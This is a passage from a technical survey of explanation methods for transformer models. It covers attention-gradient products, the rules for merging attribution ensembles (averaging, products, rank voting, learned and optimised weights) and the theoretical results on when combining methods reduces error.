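Šula tests activations alone, gradients alone, and a dictionary with its entries shuffled, and attributes the real dictionary's advantage to the meaning of its features. But shuffling also breaks the rearrangement, because the score then multiplies the gradient by an unrelated vector. The missing control is $g_t \cdot x_t$ computed directly, without an autoencoder. If it performed equally well, the gain would come from adding the patch vectors to the attention signal. That would still be a useful result, and the method would need less computation.

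The features help a person see why a gate changed. In pictures of academic gowns, a feature that responds to faces lowered the scores of the wearer's face, which is reasonable because the class is the clothing. A feature for feathers and animal skin lowered scores in 96% of the cases where it had an effect, and in pictures of vultures it removed the bird itself from the explanation.

### What multiplication cannot repair

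Multiplying attention by gradients gives a token a high score only when both factors are large. This filters out tokens that have a high attention weight but no effect on the class. However, if either factor is wrongly close to zero, the token gets a low score even when the other factor is large. For example, a decisive word in a near-certain prediction gets a low score because its gradient is close to zero.

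Multiplication also fails when both signals are wrong in the same direction. Some image transformers store information about the whole picture in a few patches, known as register tokens. *FocusViT* cites earlier work that found these patches often dominate attribution scores. The model attends to them and depends on them, so attention and gradient are both high, but the stored information has little to do with that spot in the image. As a result, the heatmap highlights a piece of background.

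The products also treat the attention pattern as fixed. A word can matter by redirecting attention, for example when "not" changes which words its neighbours attend to. The products credit the tokens that receive the redirected attention and give "not" no credit for causing the change.

The largest omission in these methods is the feed-forward blocks. The gradient reflects the effect of later feed-forward blocks on the class score, but no term assigns credit for what those blocks add to a token's vector, and the rollout update passes scores through them unchanged. Transformer Attribution does propagate relevance through them, but uses the result only at the attention matrices. Eggen and colleagues state the underlying assumption that attention is the main route by which information reaches the output. They suspect that this assumption explains why their scores often differed from Shapley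 values computed by masking the input. Šula's patch vectors include what the feed-forward blocks have added, so they recover part of the missing information, but the gates only rescale TransMM's map and cannot change an entry that is zero.

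## Rules for merging finished explanations

An ensemble of explanations needs only the methods' finished scores and a rule for merging them, so the same rule works for any model and any mix of methods. Designing a method that multiplies attention by gradients, by contrast, requires knowledge of how the model works internally.

Let $\phi_i^{(j)}$ be the score that method $j$ gives to part $i$ of the input, with $m$ methods and $d$ parts.

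### Preparing the scores

Nearly every merging procedure first rescales the scores, because otherwise the method with the largest numbers would decide the result. The choice of scaling can change the meaning of a score, as the scores (−0.2, 0, 0.6) show:

| Scaling | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum of absolute values | $\phi_i / \sum_k \lvert\phi_k\rvert$ | (−0.25, 0, 0.75) |
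| Absolute value, divided by the largest | $\lvert\phi_i\rvert / \max_k \lvert\phi_k\rvert$ | (0.33, 0, 1) |
| Min–max | $(\phi_i - \min) / (\max - \min)$ | (0, 0.25, 1) |
| Standardise | $(\phi_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$ | (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37) |
| Divide by the standard deviation | $\phi_i / \text{std}$ | (−0.59, 0, 1.77) |

The middle part had no effect on the output, but min–max scaling gives it a positive score and standardising gives it a negative one. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, warn that subtracting a mean or median during scaling can change signs. They compute the mean and standard deviation for each method over all images, so a method's weak map for one image stays weak after scaling.

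Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, averaged SHAP and LIME scores after min–max scaling for a non-transformer credit-scoring model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When methods disagree that much about order, the scaling can easily determine which feature comes first in the average.

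Merging also requires a decision about negative scores. Decker and colleagues take absolute values, which keeps the strength of the evidence but not its direction. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, kept only positive scores in their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that this made a negligible difference to the individual methods on their measures. Other researchers keep the signs. *MESD* (2026) divides each set of scores by its sum of absolute values before taking a weighted average. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which merges explanations of different models, describes the way averaging signed scores penalises strong disagreement about sign as an advantage. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues see it as a risk. If one method gives a word +0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average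 is zero, the same as for a word that both methods score as zero.

The methods must also score the same parts of the input. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, attention rollout produces 196 patch scores, and integrated gradients produces 50,176 pixel scores. *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) enlarges the rollout map to the size of the image. Enlarging adds no detail, so if every pixel gets its patch's score, the order of pixels within a patch depends only on the pixel-level methods.

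Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, average the absolute pixel scores within each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Without the absolute values, positive and negative scores in a patch would cancel. The result is coarser but closer to what a patch-based transformer receives.

### Averages

The plain average is the simplest rule:

$$\bar{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_i^{(j)}$$

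Rieger and Hansen introduced averaging as a way to merge different explanation methods, after scaling each heatmap to sum to one. They assume that a true explanation exists and that all the methods estimate it equally well. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, describe the average as the set of scores with the smallest total squared distance to the methods' scores. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so one extreme method can shift the average a lot.

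Suppose three methods, A, B and C, score the four tokens of a sentence, and each method's scores sum to one. The last three columns show the results of three merging rules. The Borda count gives a token 3 points each time a method ranks it first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

| Token | A | B | C | Average | Borda count | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.333** | 3 | 0.00225 |
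| 2 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.277 | **7** | **0.01080** |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 6 | 0.00270 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 2 | 0 |

The average ranks token 1 first, although methods B and C both rank it last, because method A's score for it is extreme enough to outweigh theirs. Borda count and the product both give first place to token 2, which no method ranks below second.

Which token has the highest average also depends on the scaling. Dividing each method's scores by their largest value, as Decker and colleagues do, gives the four tokens averages of 0.41, 0.59, 0.56 and 0.30, so token 2 ranks first. This scaling gives every method the same peak, whereas scaling scores to sum to one gives methods that concentrate on a few tokens higher peaks and therefore more influence over the top of the merged ranking. Neither scaling is obviously right, because a concentrated explanation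 may be precise or overconfident.

Bhatt and colleagues point out that the median minimises total absolute distance instead of squared distance, which makes it less sensitive to extreme values. In the example, the median gives token 1 only 0.05 and leaves tokens 2 and 3 tied at 0.30. With only two methods, the median and the average are the same.

Rieger and Hansen also proposed dividing the average by the spread between methods:

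$$\phi_i^{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\phi_i^{(j)}}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores for part $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that keeps the division stable. The rule lowers the scores of parts on which the methods disagree, because it treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It does not give less weight to the method that caused the disagreement.

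The rule's results depend largely on the constant $\epsilon$. If it is close to zero, the example gives scores of 0.83, 1.82, 1.44 and 1.41, so token 1 falls from first place to last. Rieger and Hansen, however, set $\epsilon$ to ten times the mean spread over their dataset. If the four tokens were the whole dataset, $\epsilon$ would be about 2.1 and the scores would be 0.135, 0.125, 0.115 and 0.062, the same order as the plain average. With a constant this large, the denominator hardly varies from token to token, so the rule is little more than a rescaled average.

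A very small $\epsilon$ can also give an unimportant token a high merged score. If all three methods give a token a score of 0.01, the spread is zero and the merged score is $0.01/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ that is 100, far above every token in the example.

### Products and geometric means

The product rule multiplies the methods' scores, and the geometric mean then takes the $m$-th root:

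$$P_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m}\phi_i^{(j)}, \qquad G_i = P_i^{1/m}$$

Both rules need non-negative scores. Two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and the geometric mean of two scores with opposite signs has no real value. A part gets a high merged score only if every method gives it a reasonable score, so the rules suit methods that each highlight the relevant parts along with some noise of their own. In *ViTmiX*, Hogea, Onchis and colleagues (2024) tried both rules on heatmaps of an image transformer, hoping to remove such noise.

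When explanations are merged by multiplying their scores, scaling all of one method's scores by a constant scales every product by the same constant, so the order of the parts does not change. With an average, the order can depend on whether the scores are scaled to sum to one or to have a maximum of one.

Multiplying the scores has the same weakness as multiplying attention by gradients: a zero from any one method makes the product zero. Token 4 gets 0.20 from methods B and C, but its product is zero because method A gives it zero. Preparing the scores often creates such zeros. If negative scores are set to zero, even a slightly negative score makes the product zero, and min–max scaling always turns a method's lowest score into zero. In the example, min–max scaling would give token 1 a score of zero in both B and C, so its product would also fall to zero.

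The product and the geometric mean always rank the parts identically. For non-negative numbers, taking the $m$-th root preserves order:

$$P_a > P_b \iff P_a^{1/m} > P_b^{1/m}$$

In the example, the geometric means are 0.131, 0.221, 0.139 and 0, which rank in the same order as the products. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, insertion and deletion therefore give both rules the same score, apart from rounding, while infidelity and faithfulness correlation can give them different scores.

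A test that cuts the heatmap at a threshold can score the product and the geometric mean differently. Hogea and colleagues turned heatmaps of skin-lesion photographs into outlines using Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best splits the values into a low group and a high group. They compared the outlines with reference masks. For LRP merged with attention rollout, the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 62% with the geometric mean and 45% with the product. The geometric mean had the higher overlap in all ten combinations of methods they tested on these photographs.

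The paper concludes that the geometric mean is the better rule, but its comparison supports only a narrower claim. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, and taking the square root raises small values relative to large ones. For example, 0.01 and 0.64 become 0.1 and 0.8. This moves the cut-off that Otsu's method chooses, which changes the outline. Both rules put the values in the same order, so either can produce any outline the other can, with a different cut-off. The result therefore shows how the two rules work with Otsu's method, not which parts they rank as most important.

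### Voting on ranks

Rank voting replaces the scores with their order and treats each method as a voter. It needs no common scale, and an extreme score counts no more than any other first place. Xu and colleagues applied four voting rules to image explanations. Let $r_i^{(j)}$ be the rank that method $j$ gives to part $i$, with 1 for the most important. Two of the rules give points for each rank:

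$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(d - r_i^{(j)}\big), \qquad \text{RRF}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{c + r_i^{(j)}}$$

Borda count treats every step down the ranking as equally important. This is a doubtful assumption for images, where most patches may have scores close to zero and an order that is mostly noise. A one-place difference among those patches counts as much as the difference between first and second place.

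Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), a rule from document search, gives less weight to differences in rank far down the list. The constant $c$, usually 60, controls how much less. With $c = 60$, first place is worth only 1.6% more than second, and about four times as much as place 196. On a four-token sentence, the points fall almost linearly with rank, so RRF behaves much like Borda count and puts the example's tokens in the same order (2, 3, 1, 4).

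The Kemeny–Young rule looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the methods' rankings:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}K\big(\pi,\pi^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $\pi^{(j)}$ is method $j$'s ranking and $K$ is the number of pairs of parts that two rankings put in opposite order. Bhatt and colleagues place this rule in the same family as the average and the median, with a different measure of distance. In the example, the best ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1. It disagrees with method A on three pairs, with B on none and with C on one, four in total. The Borda ranking has five disagreements in total. The two rankings differ at the bottom, where Kemeny–Young puts token 1 last because two of the three methods rank it below token 4.

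Finding the best ranking means searching all possible orders. Four tokens have only 24 orders, but 196 patches have more than $10^{365}$, so software has to use shortcuts or approximations for long lists.

The Schulze method also compares parts in pairs. Part $a$ beats part $b$ directly if most explanation methods rank $a$ higher. These majorities can form a circle, in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, so the Schulze method also considers chains of victories. The strength of a chain is the number of explanation methods supporting its weakest link. Part $a$ ranks above part $b$ if the strongest chain from $a$ to $b$ is stronger than the strongest chain from $b$ to $a$. The example has no circle, so the result follows the majorities and matches Kemeny–Young.

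According to Xu and colleagues, the theoretical case for these rules rests on two assumptions. One is that the rankings are independent of each other. The other is that they scatter around a true ranking $\pi^*$ in a particular way:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings and $\gamma$ sets how quickly large errors become rare. With $\gamma = 0.5$, each extra unit of distance makes a given ranking about 40% less likely. Xu and colleagues accept that explanations of one model are never fully independent, but found that this mattered little in their experiments. They consider the scatter assumption more important, and merge only a subset of methods whose rankings pass a statistical test of it.

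Nobody knows the true ranking, so the test uses the merged ranking instead. It can therefore show whether the rankings cluster around their consensus, but not whether that consensus is right.

### Learning weights from agreement

All the rules so far treat the methods equally. Borisov, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, try to learn from the explanations themselves which methods deserve more trust. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small network that learns how its inputs tend to occur together. Theirs has one visible unit $x_j$ for each explanation method and one hidden unit $h$, which stands for the unknown truth about whether a pixel is important. It gives each combination of values an energy

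$$E(x,h) = -\Big(\sum_j a_j x_j + b\,h + h\sum_j w_j x_j\Big)$$

and combinations with lower energy are more probable. Training adjusts $a$, $b$ and $w$ until the observed scores become as probable as possible. The merged score is the probability that the hidden unit is on, which follows from the energy formula:

$$P(h=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - \sum_j w_j x_j\big)}$$

This is a weighted sum of the methods' scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. If the whole image shared one set of weights, the ranking would therefore match that of a weighted sum. Borisov and colleagues describe training a machine for each pixel, which lets the weights differ across the image.

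The theory assumes that the methods make independent errors once the truth is fixed, so that agreement between them is evidence of reliability. Borisov and colleagues include both Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients in their ensemble, which violates this assumption because the two methods share a formula. Training cannot separate agreement caused by that formula from agreement that arises because both are right. Borisov and colleagues expect such violations to do little harm in practice.

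Training the machine also doesn't determine whether "on" means important or unimportant, because a machine with the two meanings swapped fits the data equally well. Borisov and colleagues offer two remedies. One compares the top and bottom 5% of pixels with the plain average and reverses the scores if they strongly disagree. The other computes a quality measure for both versions and keeps the better one. This second remedy gives the ensemble an advantage in any later comparison on the same measure, because the single methods get no such choice. Borisov and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, and suspect that this explains their moderate results on the insertion test.

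Another learned merger, which Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute to Zou and colleagues, trains a regression model to predict hand-drawn object outlines from the stacked explanations. This optimizes the merged maps for plausibility rather than faithfulness. When Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues ran the method, the merged maps scored highest in the centre of the image and close to zero near the edges.

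### Choosing weights with a quality score

Researchers can also weight each explanation by its measured quality. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score each method on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. A decision procedure called TOPSIS then combines the three scores into one weight, which is higher the closer the method is to the best value on each measure and the farther it is from the worst. If method $j$ gives part $i$ the rank $r_i^{(j)}$, the merged score of part $i$ is, up to rescaling, the weighted sum of $1/(r_i^{(j)})^2$ over the methods, so a first-place rank adds four times as much as a second-place rank from the same method.

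Their simplicity measure depends only on the set of ranks in an explanation. Without ties, every ranking of $d$ features contains exactly the ranks 1 to $d$, so the measure can only reflect how many features are tied. Their stated aim is only that the merged explanation should not be the worst on any measure, which is much easier than beating the best single method. They tested the rule on tabular data with random forests, which are models made of decision trees, and used ten or fewer examples per dataset in the main comparisons.

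Scoring each method separately ignores how their errors relate. Two mediocre methods that err in opposite directions may combine better than two good ones that make the same mistakes. The procedure by Decker and colleagues takes this into account by choosing all the weights together, separately for each input. The merged explanation is

$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j\,\phi^{(j)}, \qquad \omega_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_j = 1$$

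and the weights $\omega$ minimise its infidelity. The procedure perturbs the input $S$ times. For perturbation $I_s$, the error in method $j$'s forecast is

$$e_j^{(s)} = I_s^{\top}\phi^{(j)} - \big(f(x) - f(x - I_s)\big)$$

Because the weights sum to one, the error of the merged explanation is the weighted sum of these errors, $\sum_j \omega_j e_j^{(s)}$. Squaring it and averaging over the perturbations gives

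$$\min_{\omega}\ \omega^{\top} M\,\omega, \qquad M_{jk} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} e_j^{(s)}e_k^{(s)}$$

under the same two conditions on $\omega$. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The objective is also convex, meaning that it has no false minima, so standard software finds the best weights reliably.

Suppose two methods have infidelities of 0.04 and 0.09. If their errors are unrelated ($M_{12} = 0$), the best weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the merged infidelity is 0.028, lower than either. If the errors are strongly related ($M_{12} = 0.05$), the best weights are 1 and 0, so the procedure returns the better method's explanation unchanged.

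Decker and colleagues fit the weights on 50 perturbations and measure the result on 200 new ones. Each perturbation replaces a random 20% of the image with a blurred version. Testing on new perturbations can reveal whether the weights merely fit noise in the first 50, but not whether infidelity itself is flawed. Taking absolute values beforehand removes negative scores, so no choice of weights can predict that masking one region will lower the output while masking another will raise it.

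The same approach works for any quality measure that is a squared error of this kind. Decker and colleagues also minimise average sensitivity, the typical change in the explanation when the input changes slightly, either alone or together with infidelity. With seven methods, fitting for infidelity took 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per image in their tests, while fitting for sensitivity took 7.5 to 37 seconds because each altered image needs its own seven explanations. The best weight for a given method often ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 across images, so weights fitted to one image would not transfer well to another.

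## Mathematical arguments for and against a gain

Every rule for merging explanations relies on the errors of different methods at least partly cancelling out. Mathematics can show when they cancel and by how much, if the scores have a true value to approach. Several published results support combining methods, but often less strongly than the papers that cite them suggest.

### The error of an average

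Suppose a quantity has the true value $t$ and method $j$ gives it the score $s_j$. Let the weights $\omega_j$ be non-negative and sum to one, and let $\bar s = \sum_j \omega_j s_j$ be the weighted average. Each method's error splits into two parts:

$$s_j - t = (s_j - \bar s) + (\bar s - t)$$

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over the methods gives three terms. The cross term is $2(\bar s - t)\sum_j \omega_j (s_j - \bar s)$, which is zero because the deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging the other two gives

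$$(\bar s - t)^2 = \sum_j \omega_j (s_j - t)^2 - \sum_j \omega_j (s_j - \bar s)^2$$

The squared error of the averaged score equals the methods' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. Variance is never negative, so the averaged score's squared error is never larger than the methods' average squared error.

Decker and colleagues prove this for infidelity and every other measure that is an expected squared error, and relate it to a 1994 result about ensembles of neural networks. For infidelity, $t$ is the drop in the output after the tester masks a region, and $s_j$ is the drop predicted from method $j$'s scores. The equation holds for each perturbation, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

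The guarantee does not extend to the best single method, as these examples with a true value of 0.5 and equal weights show:

| Scores | Squared errors | Average of the errors | Spread | Squared error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.16 and 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 and 1.5 | 0.04 and 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

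If the true score is 0.5, scores of 0.3 and 0.7 err by the same amount in opposite directions, so averaging them removes the error. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 are both too low. Their average has a squared error of 0.09, slightly less than the mean of their squared errors (0.10), but the better score alone has a squared error of 0.04. Scores of 0.3 and 1.5 disagree far more, yet the squared error of their average is four times that of the better score, so disagreement alone does not make a good ensemble. With two methods and equal weights, the average beats the better score only if the errors have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller in absolute value.

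Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar inequality for distances. The average explanation is no farther from the optimal one than the individual explanations are on average. They conclude that aggregating does better than using a single explanation function. The inequality shows this for a method picked at random, but not for the best method.

Both results depend on how the tester measures error. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give an example, using a complexity measure that is lowest when all the importance is on one feature. The explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the lowest possible complexity, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest.

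The guarantee also does not cover removal tests that use only the order of the scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The average ranks the middle token first, though neither method does. If deleting either outer token lowers the model's output by 0.3 and deleting the middle one lowers it by 0.1, the average does worse than both methods on a test that deletes only the top-ranked token. On such tests, averaging can therefore do worse than the individual methods do on average.

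### What optimised weights guarantee

Decker and colleagues choose the weights that minimise infidelity. Since one method can receive all the weight, the best combination in principle does at least as well as the best single method on that measure.

With two methods, a short calculation shows when mixing helps. Let $M_{11}$ and $M_{22}$ be the infidelities of the better and the worse method, and let $M_{12}$ be the average product of their errors. The best weight for the worse method is

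$$\omega_2 = \frac{M_{11} - M_{12}}{M_{11} + M_{22} - 2M_{12}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The worse method therefore helps only if $M_{12} < M_{11}$. With infidelities of 0.04 and 0.09, this means that the correlation between the errors, $M_{12}/\sqrt{M_{11}M_{22}}$, must be below 0.67. A worse method needs errors that are more nearly independent to be of any use.

Non-negative weights that sum to one also keep every merged score between the lowest and the highest score in the set. If two methods give scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and the correct score is 0.5, the best choice puts all the weight on 0.3, which only matches the better method. Decker and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a weakness common to all the methods may carry over to the merged explanation.

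In practice, the software estimates the weights from a sample of $S$ perturbations, so they are only approximately the best. Decker and colleagues bound the resulting loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_{\omega} Q(\phi^{\omega}) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16m/\delta)}{S}}$$

Here $Q$ is the measure being optimised, $\hat\omega$ are the estimated weights, $m$ is the number of methods and $C$ is a constant that depends on how large the errors can get. The bound halves when the number of perturbations quadruples, and it grows only slowly as methods are added.

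At the sample size that Decker and colleagues use, however, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. With 7 methods, 50 perturbations and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.79. Their proof sets $C$ to at least five times the largest squared error of any method on any perturbation, so the bound allows a loss of almost four times that largest error, which the infidelity of a weighted average can never exceed. The bound could be informative only above about 770 perturbations. The evidence that 50 are enough therefore comes from their test on 200 new perturbations, not from the theorem. The theorem also covers only the measure and the kind of perturbation used for fitting.

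### Errors that methods share

The equation for the average takes the methods' errors as given. A standard formula from statistics shows how much averaging can help when the errors are related. Suppose each of $m$ methods has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average adds $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, then divides by $m^2$:

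$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding methods shrinks only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average as a share of a single method's variance:

| Number of methods | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the average of seven methods does less well than the average of two independent ones. The formula also assumes that all methods are equally good, which favours averaging. If one method has a variance of 0.3 and six others have a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.13 when the errors are independent and 0.50 when every correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, the best method alone would do better than the average.

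Explanation methods for one model are unlikely to have independent errors, because many of them use the same gradients. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that integrated gradients becomes input times gradient as its path shrinks towards the input. It also shows that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random noise around the input, becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If LayerNorm distorts the gradient in a transformer, all four methods use the distorted gradient. In the ensemble that Xu and colleagues tested on convolutional networks, eight of the ten methods send a signal backwards through the network and only two mask the input.

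The variance formula leaves out bias, which is an error that points the same way every time. If all the methods have the same bias $b$, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

and no number of methods reduces $b^2$. For example, if every method in a set treats the attention pattern as fixed, their average undervalues words like "not" just as each method does.

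*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit when averaging over models instead of methods. To find which variables matter in the data, it compares averaging the importance scores of several trained models with averaging the models' predictions and explaining the result. Averaging the scores reduces random variation but keeps the error from each model's imperfect fit to the data. Averaging the predictions reduces that error too, because the combined model predicts better. This remedy is not available when the goal is to explain one particular model, because the combined model is a different model and a faithful explanation has to reproduce the original's mistakes.

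### Voting as estimation

Rank voting has its own mathematical defence, which starts from the noise model that Xu and colleagues use, with independent rankings scattered around a true ranking $\pi^*$. The probability of seeing all the rankings is then the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(m)} \mid \pi^*) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi^{(j)},\pi^*)} = e^{-\gamma \sum_j d(\pi^{(j)},\pi^*)}$$

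The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings. If $d$ counts the pairs of parts that two rankings put in opposite order, choosing this ranking is the Kemeny–Young rule. If $d$ adds up the squared differences in rank, minimizing the total distance gives the Borda count. Which rule is better therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the methods make.

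In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) trace the idea that votes are noisy estimates of a correct ranking to Condorcet. His 18th-century model assumes that each voter orders any two candidates correctly with a probability above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm ask which voting rules give the best estimate of the correct ranking under some noise model. Every rule that adds up points for each rank qualifies, including the Borda count and, by the same proof, reciprocal rank fusion.

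A voting rule cannot be the best estimate under any model with independent votes if it can give the same winner for two separate groups of voters but a different winner when the groups vote together. Under such a model, two sets of votes that each favour the same answer must also favour it when combined. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) cites an older theorem showing that, given two mild conditions, the only rules for choosing winners that always avoid this inconsistency are those that add up points. The Schulze method compares pairs, so it appears to lack the justification that Xu and colleagues give for it and the other three rules.

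All of this requires independent votes. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without independence, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some noise model, so the existence of such a model is no longer a reason to prefer one rule over another. Dependence can also change the result. In the earlier four-token example, the Kemeny–Young rule put token 1 last, although method A ranked it first. If the ensemble also contained two near-copies of A, three of the five votes would repeat A's ranking, and the rule would return that ranking, with token 1 first, even though the two extra votes contain no new information about the model.

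Xu and colleagues found that making explanations independent changed little, but they made them independent by training separate models on separate data. This removes the dependence between models but not the dependence between two gradient methods applied to the same model, which is the usual case for an ensemble of explanations.

### Theorems about the best method

Researchers often argue for combining explanation methods by citing proofs that no single method is best. Decker and colleagues cite two such proofs, one by Han and colleagues and one by Bilodeau and colleagues. Both are sound, but they support combining methods less directly than they first appear to.

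Han and colleagues show that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all do the same kind of job. Each finds the linear function $g$ that best matches the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

The methods differ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, which determines how the input varies, and in the loss $\ell$, which scores the match. For example, occlusion switches off one feature at a time, while SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to all of them. Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme, and Han and colleagues do not analyse attention weights.

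Their "no free lunch" theorem follows from this view. If an explanation matches the model closely in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error that any single linear function can achieve over all inputs. For a linear model, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

The theorem is about neighbourhoods around one input, not about different models, and it applies to any linear explanation. A weighted average of linear functions is also linear, so every explanation merged this way has a neighbourhood where it fails, just like the explanations that went into it. The theorem is a reason to choose the neighbourhood first. Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that the best explanation is then the one fitted to that neighbourhood.

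Their experiments support this. They trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and input times gradient did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method scores each feature using only that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

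Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 1$. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be 1. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it might climb to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and be falling at $x = 1$. The score is the same in both cases, so the user cannot tell from it whether raising $x$ a little would raise or lower the output.

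Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any number of features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score from every complete and linear method at once. If a user has to decide between two kinds of local behaviour from the scores alone, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of detecting a behaviour that is present and of correctly ruling out one that is absent. Guessing at random achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than a guess.

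Merging does not help on these models. SHAP and integrated gradients with the same baseline give the same score, so any average of the two gives that score too. Adding a plain gradient brings in new information, because the gradient reliably detects sufficiently small effects. But the gradient is more useful alone for this purpose, since averaging it with the SHAP value, which does not help detect such effects, would obscure it.

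These are worst cases that might not arise in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small neural networks on real data. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and at finding features to which the model is sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The theorem also assumes that features vary over a range, which suits pixels better than words that are either present or absent.

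*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that a model's output and gradient at one point give no information about nearby predictions if the model could be any polynomial, because for every pattern of nearby labels, some polynomial fits it and has the same output and gradient at that point. The gradient is informative only if the model is restricted, for example by a limit on how quickly its gradient can change.

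### Attention, gradients and LIME in one small transformer

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out exactly how the different scores relate for a text classifier with a single attention layer, whose output depends on what the classification token collects through attention. With one head, the output is $f = W\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, $v_t$ is its value vector and $W$ is the final linear layer.

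The attention explanation is just $\alpha_t$. The gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^{\top}W^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^{\top} q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that turn the input vector into a value and a key, $q$ is the classification token's query and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term is the effect of changing the token's content while attention stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token gets, and it vanishes when the token's value vector is close to the average.

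LIME removes random sets of words, replaces them with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the outputs. For long texts its score is approximately

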